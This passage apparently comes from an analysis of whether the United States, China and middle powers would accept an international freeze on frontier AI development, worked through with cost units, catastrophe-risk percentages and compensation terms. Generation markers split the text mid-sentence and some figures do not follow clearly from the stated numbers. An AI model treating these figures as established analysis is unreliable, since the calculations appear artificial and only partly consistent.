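China's remaining loss is 2.5, which is below 3.1, so it gains slightly by signing. But a shorter term helps only if the world uses the time well. If the danger partly returned when the freeze ended, so that the overall chance of disaster fell only from 5 to 3.5 per cent, each country could bear a loss of just 1.6 and both should refuse. Finke's organization would therefore have to fund safety research as well as write conditions.

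The United States would be less likely to sign at these figures. Its costs total 2.6, which leaves less than half a unit to cover the growth its companies would forgo. The largest cost in the table, letting China catch up, depends on a forecast, because the United States loses nothing by it if China would have caught up in a race anyway. The table assumes American officials value the lead at 3 units and see a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, which gives a cost of 1.2. If they were certain of keeping it, that cost would be 3, the total would rise to 4.4, and they would refuse. Both governments can be overconfident about winning, and the more confident they are, the harder it is to find terms they would accept.

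If a freeze would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 3, each country can bear a loss of up to 7.2 units. The United States would then have 4.6 units left to cover forgone growth, and it could probably sign. American officials who believe the risk is that high, as Amodei does, have little reason to reject a package like this merely because it ends their lead.

Other states need separate terms. A country that only uses AI might lose 1 or 2 units from having fewer new models, so it would gain from the freeze even at the low-risk figures, though it could still fairly ask for a share of the benefits. A middle power that gave up serious plans to build its own frontier models might lose more, and need an elected seat and help with chips. Suppose such countries had a combined economy half the size of America's and needed compensation worth 4 per cent of their prospects on average. This would cost the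 United States about 2 per cent of its prospects, or 1 per cent if China paid half. At the low-risk figures, neither country could afford even that. At the higher-risk figures, the United States could pay its half and still have 3.6 units to cover the growth it gave up.
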